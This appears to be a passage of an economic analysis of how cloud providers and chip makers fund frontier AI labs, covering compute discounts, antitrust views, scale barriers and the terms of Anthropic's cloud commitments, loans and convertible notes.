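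A small shareholding achieves very little of this price reduction. If the provider owned 14% of the lab, its best price for compute would fall to about $5.70 and the customer's price to about $7.85. A stake of that size gives a backer only a weak motive to cut its margin or to harm rivals.

A minimum spending commitment can do more than the shares to encourage the lab to serve more customers. Until the lab has used up the promised sum, extra compute costs it nothing, so the provider's margin no longer deters it. The drawback is the lock-in described earlier.

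### When integration helps and when it hurts

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, weigh the gain from removing a supplier's fee against the loss of freedom to switch. The supplier is a model developer, and the customer is a company that builds an application, such as the coding tool Cursor, on the developer's model. For a cloud provider and a lab, the price of compute would take the place of the fee, and fitting the lab's software to the provider's chips would take the place of adapting the model. The parallel is loose, and Xu and colleagues do not claim that their economic model matches any real partnership.

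In the first of two periods, the application maker has only one model to choose from. It decides how much effort, *Q*, to put into adapting it, and more effort means a better application and more use. It earns θ per unit of use and pays the developer a fee, *w*. The effort costs *c* × *Q*² / (1 + η), where η measures how open the model is, meaning how much information and tooling the developer releases to make adaptation easier. The most profitable level of effort is

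*Q* = (1 + η)(θ − *w*) / 2*c*

If the two firms merge, the fee disappears and the application maker keeps all of θ. In one of the paper's examples, θ is 5, the higher of two possible fees is 2.5, *c* is 1 and full openness is 1.5. Removing that fee at full openness doubles effort from 3.1 to 6.3. The fee only moved money between the two firms, but it discouraged work worth more than its cost.

A rival model arrives in the second period. The application maker's experience with the first model makes that model cheaper to keep using, but the information released by the first model's developer also makes the rival cheaper to adapt, by 60% in this example. An independent application maker switches if the rival is the better deal. The merged firm must stay with its own model, so its users lose any gain from switching.

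The table applies the paper's formulas to these values, with a fee of 0.5 for the rival's model.

| | Effort, period one | Effort, period two | Joint profit | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate firms; the application maker switches | 3.1 | 14.1 | 43 | 104 |
| Merged; experience cuts adaptation costs by 38% | 6.3 | 10.2 | 41 | 71 |
| Merged; experience cuts them by 48% | 6.3 | 12.1 | 46 | 93 |
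| Merged; experience cuts them by 54% | 6.3 | 13.7 | 50 | 113 |

The merger hurts both the firms and their users if experience counts for little, and helps both if it counts for a lot. In the 48% case, the firms would want to merge even though their users would be worse off, so the companies wanting a deal is poor evidence that it helps anyone else. When experience counts for so much that an independent application maker would have stayed anyway, the merger removes the fee without preventing a useful switch.

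A partnership can bring the gain from a lower fee without the harm from the tie. Xu and colleagues find that welfare rises if the merged firm is allowed to use the rival's model for some of its work. The defence is therefore most convincing for deals that combine cheap compute with freedom to buy elsewhere. But their economic model includes only one application maker, so it can't show what happens to competitors without such a partner.

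### Why officials held back

In November 2024, the Justice Department proposed in the search case that Google be required to sell its stakes in AI companies. Google replied that the proposal would "chill our investment in artificial intelligence", according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Anthropic told the court that a rushed sale could depress its value and make it harder to raise capital, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight*.

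A sale of Google's existing shares would not have taken cash out of Anthropic. It would have hurt the company later if a lower share price had made raising money more expensive, or if Google had stopped investing. Anthropic's warning therefore shows that a forced sale could hurt it, but not that other investors would have refused to replace Google.

In March 2025, the Department of Justice dropped its proposal to force Google to sell its AI investments because evidence indicated a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space" (*Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment*, 2025). It remained concerned that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked for advance notice of new investments instead. Anthropic, which like Google had billions of dollars at stake, objected to that too. It argued that without Google's investments, "only the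 largest tech giants" would dominate the frontier (Godoy, *Anthropic says DOJ proposal in Google search case could chill AI investment*, 2025).

Two Republican members of the FTC, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted in January 2025 to publish the agency's staff report on the partnerships but dissented from Section 5, which lists possible effects on competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson called that section speculation and told readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the partnerships themselves.

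Neither commissioner endorsed the deals. Ferguson warned against rushing to regulate AI, but also wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies "do not control AI innovators in order to blunt any potential competitive threats". In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), Holyoak accepted that the report left "no doubt" about the significant roles of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI markets, and suggested examining whether contracts between such companies could restrict free speech. If the study is too narrow to show that the partnerships are harmful, it also cannot rule out harm.

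### A few challengers and everyone else

Even if the money has created strong rivals to Google, it may have left all the other labs worse off. The new rivals may also compete less than critics of their backers had hoped. In August 2026 the anti-monopoly group Economic Liberties complained in *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* that Anthropic had retreated from the consumer market to focus on businesses while committing $200 billion to Google's cloud services and chips. Anthropic's later filing gives a minimum of $121.3 billion. The group's timeline does not show that Google caused the retreat, since business customers may be more profitable.

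Barnett answers the wider objection by arguing that antitrust law protects competition rather than particular competitors. Suppose a small lab needs to charge at least $4 for a service that sells for $4.50. Two well-funded labs enter and the price falls to $3.60. The small lab closes, but its customers now pay less than the $4 it needed to charge.

This reply is persuasive if the small lab was less efficient, but it fails if the lab needed $4 only because a backer had made its compute more expensive, or if the price goes back up after the lab closes. Barnett accepts that dominant companies sometimes shut out rivals that are just as efficient, and treats the case against Microsoft over the Netscape browser as a sound example of the theory. Microsoft gave its own browser away with Windows and used restrictive contracts to keep Netscape's away from users. A small lab may also have high costs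 because it is small, in which case it would struggle no matter who paid for its competitors' computing.

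## The case that scale and scarce chips are the real barrier

On a third view, the cost of developing a frontier model and the shortage of chips do more to keep competitors out than anything in the funding deals. Both obstacles would remain even if no cloud provider or chip maker owned a share in any lab.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides a developer's costs into three: training a model, adapting it to a particular use, and producing each answer. Training is a large expense that doesn't change with the number of customers, so a lab with ten times as many customers spreads the same bill over ten times the sales. Adapting the model costs far less than training it, and each answer costs little to produce. Because the same model can check computer code, plan a holiday or edit a report, a lab that has paid for the training can enter another market cheaply.

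Computing power also helps a lab attract researchers and obtain training data. Researchers prefer employers with enough chips for cutting-edge work, and a lab that runs short of text can use its machines to generate artificial training data. Korinek and Vipra found fierce competition in November 2024, but thought economies of scale might push the industry towards fewer firms.

### How many labs a market can support

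Suppose a competitive model costs *F* a year to develop. The cost recurs because last year's best model soon faces cheaper equivalents. Let *P* be the whole market's operating profit before that cost, meaning the labs' revenue minus what they spend on producing answers for customers. If *N* equal labs share the market, each gets *P*/*N* and survives only if that covers *F*, so

*N* ≤ *P* / *F*

The table uses invented figures.

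| | *P* | *F* | Labs that can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $60bn | $15bn | 4 |
| Demand doubles | $120bn | $15bn | 8 |
| Training cost doubles | $60bn | $30bn | 2 |
| Demand triples and training cost rises 3.5-fold | $180bn | $52.5bn | 3 |

In the last row the market is three times as large, yet one lab has to leave because costs grew faster than profits.

The formula makes entry look easier than it is because it assumes that *P* stays the same when a new lab arrives. In practice, another lab usually forces prices down. If the fourth lab's arrival cut *P* from $60 billion to $52 billion, each lab would earn $13 billion, which is less than the $15 billion it needs, and only three could stay. In the extreme case, where customers see no difference between the products, two sellers are enough to drive the price down to the cost of producing an answer, which leaves nothing to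 pay for training. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to this point in 2024, when many observers believed the leading labs' prices barely covered their running costs.

Labs can continue this way only while investors pay for training in the hope of later profits. There may therefore be more labs today than the market can support, so the critics' worry about the advantage of wealthy backers is still relevant.

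Recent history does not fit a strict version of the scale argument well. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described a market in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4, even though frontier training had become more expensive. But GPT-4 was 20 months old by then, and matching an old model is much easier than matching the newest one.

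### What a frontier model costs

Outsiders can only estimate *F*. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* collects estimates for OpenAI's models: about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, $4 million to $5 million for GPT-3 in 2020, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023, and roughly $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Training costs at the frontier rise about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate, a successor to GPT-4.5 would cost $4 billion to $5 billion in late 2026, near the bottom of the range Amodei forecast in 2024.

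That is an extrapolation, and labs do not always use more computing power for each new model. OpenAI used less computing power for the initial training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it got better results by putting more work into refining a smaller model.

The cost of a single training run is also only part of *F*. As Korinek and Vipra point out, most estimates leave out the trial runs before the final one, and a lab has to pay its researchers too. Anthropic spent just under $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, or about $40 billion a year at that rate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of running models for customers. If half of the current spending went on developing models, *F* would be about $20 billion before salaries, and a market with six such labs would have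 to yield at least $120 billion a year in operating profit.

### Why answers get cheaper while frontier models get dearer

The cost of reaching a given test score with an AI model has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI. The researchers looked for the cheapest way to reach set scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year. It also finds that running the newest models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year.

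These measurements track the price of an answer at a fixed level of ability. They exclude the cost of training, which can rise at the same time because the frontier keeps moving. Cheaper chips do not offset the growth in training. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more computing power each year, according to Epoch AI, but frontier developers use five times as much computing power to train each year's models as the year before. Spending therefore rises about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49), close to Epoch AI's own figure.

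Training methods improve, so a lab that matches a model's performance later pays less than the first lab did. Suppose the cost of matching today's best model falls by two-thirds each year, while the cost of training a new frontier model rises 3.5-fold.

| | Training that year's frontier model | Matching today's best model |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $1bn | $1bn |
| In one year | $3.5bn | $333m |
| In two years | $12.3bn | $111m |

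After two years, the follower pays less than 1% of what the frontier lab pays, but the price of what it sells has also fallen sharply. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a lab whose answers never improve must sell 13 times as many of them each year to keep the same revenue.

Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. Roodman and Bye estimate the fall at 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later, and suggest that the first labs to reach a level can briefly charge a premium for it. If most of the profit comes during that short period, cheap imitation helps customers and companies that build applications much more than it helps a lab trying to recover its training costs. Some of the fall could also come from labs using investors' money to sell at a loss.

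### Scarce chips, memory and sites

More money cannot quickly increase the supply of machines. Korinek and Vipra cite a February 2024 Wells Fargo estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs. Several companies elsewhere in the supply chain appear to have near-monopolies on certain technologies, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. The fast memory that feeds data to AI chips is a growing part of the problem. It rose from 52% of the chips' component costs in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build.

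In April 2026, the largest cloud companies were on course to spend nearly $700 billion that year on AI infrastructure, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even this would not meet demand. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, while the amount used in a frontier training run grows fivefold. If both trends continue, a single run's share of new supply will double each year.

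A shortage can limit the number of labs more tightly than *P*/*F* does. If there is only enough electricity and equipment for 10 gigawatts across all frontier labs, and each lab needs 2.5, only four can compete, even if the market is profitable enough for eight. In the short run, backers' money can only raise chip prices or change which four labs get the chips.

Scarce chips are less of a barrier than they seem. Most AI computing power probably goes to work other than frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. A lab with enough money could therefore outbid other users, if suppliers sell to the highest bidder.

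A frontier lab needs an enormous amount of compute, but having more than its rivals does not guarantee a better model either. Anthropic almost certainly had much less computing power than OpenAI in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that in March 2026 Anthropic scored slightly higher than OpenAI on Arena, a ranking in which people vote between models' answers.

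### If anyone can download a good model

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that owning a frontier model is no longer worth much, because customers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Its main example is DeepSeek's R1, which matched or beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning in January 2025. R1 reportedly cost less than $6 million to train. DeepSeek saved computing power by using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters at each step. Other developers could do the same, because DeepSeek published its methods and most training text comes from the public internet.

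Open-weight models lower *P*, because a customer with a free alternative will not pay a large margin. This helps startups that build products on downloaded models, and anyone who rents out machines to run them, including the large cloud providers. But a lower *P* supports fewer labs that make their money by selling access to their own models. Open weights may therefore make it harder to start a frontier lab, even while making it easier to start other AI companies.

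The $6 million figure probably understates the cost of imitation, since reported training costs usually leave out trial runs. The performance gap between open-weight and other models also reopened in 2025 after briefly closing, according to Stanford HAI. The gap was still modest in March 2026, when Anthropic scored 1,503 on Arena and DeepSeek scored 1,424. Under the ranking's formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 61% of the time. But votes on short answers are a poor guide to performance on long, difficult tasks, which may be the ones customers pay most for.

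The economist Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they appear, because frontier labs' own models also become cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This should help the labs keep their customers, but it does not protect their margins on work an open model can do equally well, because the free model still limits what they can charge.

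Somebody also has to pay to train the open models. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it earns its money from advertising. By early 2026, most of the leading open reasoning models came from China, whose six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI.

### How scale and subsidy interact

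People who think scale is the main barrier agree with the critics that entry is hard, but they don't take the small number of labs as proof that backers did anything wrong. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites a warning by the economist Carl Shapiro that a market can become concentrated because efficient firms win customers. The importance of scale doesn't rule out wrongdoing by backers, however. In *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, Corrigan (2025) argues that the economics of AI development favour large incumbents, and that these companies can also use their control of computing power to pick winners.

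All three views can be right about the same market. In the starting example, *P* is $60 billion, *F* is $15 billion and four labs survive. If backers supply their labs with compute at $3 billion a year below the market price, each of these labs needs to earn only $12 billion, so the market can support five of them. Customers gain another competitor, as the defenders predict. But a lab without a backer still needs $15 billion, and a fifth of the market yields only $12 billion, so it fails, as the critics predict. With or without the subsidy, the market has room for only a handful of labs, as those who see scale as the real barrier argue.

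The subsidy might also have made *F* larger. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that American labs knew how to train models more cheaply but had little reason to do so while their suppliers were funding them. If so, the backers helped create the scale barrier. Google's spending is some evidence against this, because Google pays for its own computing and gains no outside revenue by wasting it. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, compared with about 1.7 million for OpenAI. However, Google could have been matching a rival whose spending the subsidy had inflated.

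Defenders of the funding think the main obstacle is finding enough money. But after studying Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. That supports the view that scarce chips are the barrier, although Anthropic's expansion relies partly on guarantees from Google and Broadcom. A lab without such guarantees might be unable to borrow enough long before chip supply limited its growth.

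### Evidence that could separate them

Large customers usually get lower prices, whether or not the seller owns a stake in them. Identifying a subsidy would require comparing two labs that buy the same amount of computing for the same period and are equally likely to pay, where the seller owns part of only one. If that lab is charged less, scale cannot explain the difference. The FTC staff's finding about discounts for partner labs does not include this comparison.

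A glut of chips would provide another test. If labs without a backer could then get machines as quickly and cheaply as backed labs of the same size, scarcity had probably been the barrier. If they still waited longer or paid more, favouritism would be a better explanation. Small labs might keep struggling in either case, because training would still be expensive even with cheaper chips.

If a backer withdraws and other investors quickly replace the money on similar terms, the lab was probably not receiving much of a subsidy. Elon Musk's xAI offers further evidence, as a well-funded newcomer with no cloud provider behind it. Korinek and Vipra note that it reached the top three on a leading ranking within 17 months of its founding, and conclude that the frontier is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". Very few people can spend that much, as one would expect if scale is the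 barrier.

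## Are the favoured labs paying less than the market price?

Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the favoured labs pay less than the market price for computing power. The contracts that Anthropic published in October 2026 show how much it must pay its suppliers but not how much computing power it gets for the money. They reveal more about the loans and share purchases. Amazon's $6.2 billion of convertible loans probably were not a gift, although they look more like one than any other item does.

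### The discounts FTC staff found

FTC staff found that some partner labs got much bigger discounts than certain advertised ones, which is the most direct official evidence of favourable prices. How much this proves depends on which price the labs' price is compared with. If a machine's list price is $10 an hour, an ordinary long-term customer with Google's advertised 56% discount pays $4.40. A partner lab that gets 70% off pays $3.00, so it seems to receive a subsidy of $1.40 an hour.

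But companies that spend billions rarely pay the advertised price. If an unconnected customer of the same size could negotiate 68% off an advertised price of $10, it would pay $3.20, and a lab paying $3 would be getting a subsidy of 20 cents rather than $7. Staff did not study such private discounts, so their evidence fits either figure.

The FTC study also predates Anthropic's current agreements with the three large cloud providers, which it signed in November 2025 or later. FTC staff described labs that had to spend a large portion of their backer's investment on its cloud. By November 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, far more than the roughly $18 billion Amazon had invested in it.

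Those two sums are not directly comparable, because Anthropic will pay over ten years. At 9% interest, $11 billion a year for ten years is worth about $71 billion today. That is still nearly four times Amazon's investment, so most of the money must come from Anthropic's customers or from other investors.

### The minimum commitments

The amended prospectus of 2 November 2026 sets out the minimums. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) divides each one by the length of its contract in years to get a yearly average.

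| Provider | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5bn |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0bn |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7bn |

Google's minimum had been $114.5 billion in the first version of the prospectus, a week earlier. Microsoft's minimum rose to $47.2 billion in the final version, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

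If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. The Microsoft contract is a little less strict, since Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

Even a small discount would be worth a lot on contracts this large. If Anthropic paid 5% less than an unconnected buyer would for the same computing, it would save about $14.5 billion over the three contracts.

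### Why the published totals differ

Estimates of Anthropic's total spending commitments run from $417 billion to $901 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) both use the first version of the prospectus but add up different items. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) uses the 2 November amendment, and *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) uses the 10 November amendment.

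| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $389.9bn | Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX only | Kahn |
| $417bn | Deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last one to 20 years | Forlini |
| At least $475bn | Cloud computing from all the main suppliers | Kahn |
| $542bn to $567bn | The $417bn, plus capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
| Up to $750bn | Cloud computing plus leases of chips | Kahn |
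| $895.4bn | Purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after 30 September | Rijo |
| $900.9bn | The same, updated to 10 November | EconoTimes |

The $389.9 billion is the sum of Google's original $114.5 billion, Amazon's $110 billion, Microsoft's $44.9 billion and up to $120.5 billion for capacity rented from SpaceX. Leases probably explain much of the gap between the lower and higher totals. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

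Anthropic reportedly promised to spend $200 billion with Google over five years, well above the contractual minimum. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) attributes the figure to The Information, a technology news site, which cited one person with knowledge of the deal. The figure may include some of the further $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to use between 2028 and 2031. The prospectus leaves those chips out of its table of obligations.

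About half of the $900.9 billion falls due before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. These totals show how much Anthropic has promised its suppliers, but they don't measure a subsidy, because a lab that was overcharged would have a larger total than one that got a discount for the same compute.

### Is a discount for commitment a subsidy?

Anthropic told investors that its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was partly due to $5.0 billion of short-term compute, about half of its computing bill for the quarter. It said this compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. So although three large cloud providers were among its shareholders, Anthropic was paying higher, short-notice prices for much of the compute it used.

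The company did not say how much more it paid. At a premium of 13%, it would have spent about $575 million extra, slightly more than its operating loss of $567 million.

The gap between short-term and long-term prices is not itself a subsidy, because the lab gives up something valuable to get the lower price. Let *S* be the short-term price of a year's computing, *C* the price under a commitment, and *p* the chance that demand disappoints and the lab needs only a fraction *u* of the machines. Under the commitment it pays *C* whatever happens. Without one, it pays *S* in a good year and *u* × *S* in a bad one. The two cost the same on average when

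*p* = (*S* − *C*) / [*S* × (1 − *u*)]

Suppose the machines cost $12.5 billion at short notice and $10 billion under a commitment, and a bad year would halve the lab's needs. The commitment is then cheaper on average if the chance of a bad year is below 40%.

Anthropic evidently thinks its risk is lower than that. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it should beat about nine times out of ten. With a 10% chance of a bad year, the lab in the example would pay $11.9 billion on average without a commitment, so committing saves it $1.9 billion.

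Any large customer that commits to buying computing power might get the same discount as a favoured lab, since the provider benefits from knowing that somebody will pay for its buildings and chips. Suppose a lab pays $10 billion under such a commitment, 20% less than the short-term price of $12.5 billion. If an unconnected cloud company would charge $9.5 billion for an identical commitment, the lab is overpaying by $500 million despite its discount.

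Anthropic's minimum payments are a risk because it would owe them even if its revenue fell, and its customers have made few matching commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn.

A long contract also risks locking the lab into a price that ends up above the market price. If a contract fixed the price of a unit of computing in 2026, and chips kept getting cheaper at the rate Epoch AI estimates, the lab would be paying about seven times the going rate after five years. If the contract's prices follow the market instead, the same dollars buy more computing as prices fall. Whether Amazon's ten-year contract is a bargain may depend more on how its prices adjust than on the initial discount.

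### Shares and conditional money

The size of any subsidy also depends on the price the suppliers paid for their shares. They paid the public price for their $26 billion of Anthropic stock at the listing. Anthropic paid its banks no fee on those shares, compared with about 56 cents on each share sold to the public, which saved it roughly $176 million. That is less than 1% of the money raised, and the banks rather than the suppliers gave it up.

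Amazon's earlier purchases are harder to judge. It bought $5 billion of non-voting preferred stock in each of two funding rounds during the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The later round raised $65 billion, so Amazon supplied less than a tenth of it. A backer with such a small share of a round has little power to inflate the price, although other suppliers may also have bought stock.

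The backers have promised more money, with conditions:

- **Amazon** had $15 billion left to provide under a $20 billion facility in mid-2026. The money becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and the facility expires 30 months after the listing, according to Cape Fear Advisors.
- **Google** can make $30 billion of funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo. In October Forlini counted $20 billion of possible financing from Google, and the $10 billion of shares that Google then bought at the listing reduces what remains.
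- **AMD** agreed in July 2026 to buy up to $5 billion of stock as part of a deal to supply hardware. Its $2.5 billion purchase at the listing counts towards that.

A promise of future funding works like insurance, so it is worth most if it pays out when nobody else will lend. Google's funding depends on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. Anthropic may therefore get nothing from Google if it misses them, just when other investors are also losing interest, and it can probably raise money elsewhere on good terms if it meets them. Amazon's money arrives along with new machines, so it helps pay for expansion but would do little to help a lab survive a slump.

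The annual value of such a promise is the amount promised, multiplied by the chance that the lab receives it and by how much less it costs per year than the best alternative funding. If the amount is $20 billion, the chance is one half and the money costs two percentage points a year less than other funding, the promise is worth $200 million a year, which is a substantial subsidy but far smaller than the headline $20 billion.

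### Was Amazon's loan a gift?

Parts of Amazon's $8.0 billion convertible loan had been converted into preferred stock by early 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and $6.2 billion remained at the listing.

The calculation most favourable to the critics assumes that Amazon charged no interest. The notes Anthropic can issue to Broadcom carry 9% interest, which is a rough benchmark. At that rate, a lender that charges no interest on $6.2 billion gives up $558 million a year.

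However, Amazon also received the right to take shares instead of repayment. The subsidy is

Subsidy = amount lent − (value today of the repayment + value today of the right to convert)

If the loan lasts five years, the promise to repay $6.2 billion is worth $4.03 billion today at a 9% discount rate, which leaves a gap of $2.17 billion. The loan is a subsidy only if the right to convert it was worth less than $2.17 billion when Amazon made the loan.

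The Black–Scholes formula, a standard way to price the right to buy a share at a fixed price, gives an estimate. Its main input is volatility, or how much a share's yearly return tends to vary. The calculation below assumes a safe interest rate of 4% and a conversion price equal to the shares' value on the day of the loan.

| Volatility | Value of the right to convert | Result for Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
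| 30%, roughly that of a large, established company | $2.1bn | Close to break-even |
| 60%, more like that of a young technology company | $3.4bn | Overpays by $1.2bn |

On these assumptions the "interest-free" loan was expensive, even with a higher benchmark rate. At 13%, the rate on Broadcom's notes during a breach period, the gap would grow to $2.8 billion, still less than the $3.4 billion the right to convert would be worth for a young technology company. The loan would look more generous if Amazon had agreed to a conversion price well above the shares' value at the time.

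In hindsight, the loan looks far more expensive. The notes convert into 1.84 billion shares at about $3.37 each, while public investors paid $83 a share at the listing. At that price, Amazon's claim was worth $146.6 billion more than the loan, which equals about 260 years of forgone interest at 9%. The value had risen very quickly, as Amazon estimated that its notes were worth $45.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026).

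But whether the loan was a gift depends on what the two companies could reasonably expect when they signed. Anthropic might have failed, and Amazon would then have lost most of its money, as any lender to a young company might. Amazon later did very well out of the deal, but that does not show the original terms were unfair to Anthropic.

Anthropic's other shareholders bear the cost, because they own a smaller part of the company than they would if it had borrowed from a bank. Some of that cost already appears in the accounts. Of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of 2026, $72.4 billion was a non-cash loss from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar claims on its shares.

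Amazon's contract caps its ownership at 12%, so only part of its loan converted at the listing, into 293 million shares. The rest became new notes, which convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, or are repayable in cash when they mature. The cap therefore delays conversion but does not remove Amazon's gain. Without it, Amazon would have held 23.6% of the company. Amazon held 14.6% after the listing, so the cap is presumably based on a wider count of shares than that percentage is.

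The new notes also protect Amazon against a collapse in the share price. They convert into shares at the lowest of the listing price, a ten-day average of the market price and $3.37. If the share price fell below $3.37, Amazon would receive more shares for each dollar it lent.

### Broadcom's notes

Broadcom's $42 billion of notes are easier to value because they have a stated interest rate of 9%. If Anthropic used all of them, it would save $420 million in the first year for each percentage point above 9% that an unconnected lender would charge. The subsidy would be $1.26 billion if that lender charged 12%, but Anthropic would be overpaying by $420 million if the lender charged 8%.

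Anthropic's finances suggest that 9% is not much below the market rate today. At the end of September 2026 it had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments, almost twice its $69.8 billion of commitments for the next 12 months. Its finances were weaker when it signed the Broadcom agreement in March. The notes give Anthropic the option to borrow at 9% instead of paying the rent in cash, and it has little reason to use them if a bank offers a lower rate. If it uses them heavily while it has cash to spare, that would suggest that other lenders want more than 9%.

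A separate deal comes closer to showing what outside lenders think. *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion Financing*, a Broadcom press release (2026), describes a new company that will borrow from banks and investors, buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom has promised to support the value of the used equipment, up to the amount of the debt repaid first. The investment firm Blackstone is providing the committed part of the riskier debt, which is repaid second.

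Broadcom's support probably lowers the interest rate on the safer debt. If it cut the rate by two percentage points and the savings were passed on through lower rent, Anthropic could save up to $200 million a year on every $10 billion borrowed. The rate Blackstone charges would be a good guide to the market price of lending against Anthropic's promises, but the announcement does not give it.

A low interest rate would not by itself show that Anthropic pays less than the market price, because Broadcom also charges it rent of about $125.2 billion over a five-year lease. Setting that rent 1% too high would bring Broadcom an extra $1.25 billion over the lease, roughly the cost of lending $42 billion for a year at three percentage points below the market rate. A supplier that also lends can recover a discount on one contract through another, so a fair test has to consider the contracts together.

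### Computing costs against revenue

Anthropic's computing costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The quarterly figures show that the improvement then partly reversed. The figures for the first quarter of 2026 are approximate because they come from subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals.

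| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About $1.2bn | About $2.3bn | About 200% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7bn | About $3.4bn | About 71% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 58% |

Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research alone in the first half of 2026. That is more than the $9.0 billion that Zinner's percentage implies for all of Anthropic's computing, so Kahn's figure probably includes other research costs.

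The falling share of revenue spent on computing is weak evidence of a subsidy. Anthropic attributes the fall to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had ordered in advance. A lab paying the full market price would show the same pattern if its sales rose fourteenfold in a year, as Anthropic's did. The rise in the third quarter also fits this explanation, because the company ran out of cheap capacity and had to buy more at short notice. If that extra capacity had cost 20% less, computing would have taken about 52% of revenue instead of 58%.

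A high share would not prove that a lab was overpaying either, because the lab might be training a larger model for customers it expects next year. To detect a subsidy from the accounts, one would need to know how much computing power the money bought.

### The prices that would settle it

Anthropic blacked out large parts of the contracts it published. US securities rules let a company leave out terms it keeps confidential and considers immaterial to investors. According to Rijo, the missing terms include the price of each chip pod (a group of chips wired together to work as one machine), the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the units of capacity tied to Amazon's, and several of the prices at which loans turn into shares.

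The price per pod matters most. Together with the number of pods and their delivery dates, it would show what Anthropic pays for a given amount of computing and whether that price falls over time, which determines whether a long commitment is a good deal. The missing conversion prices would let readers value the loans as of the day they were signed, without guessing what the shares were worth. Google's revenue targets would show how likely Anthropic was to receive the conditional money.

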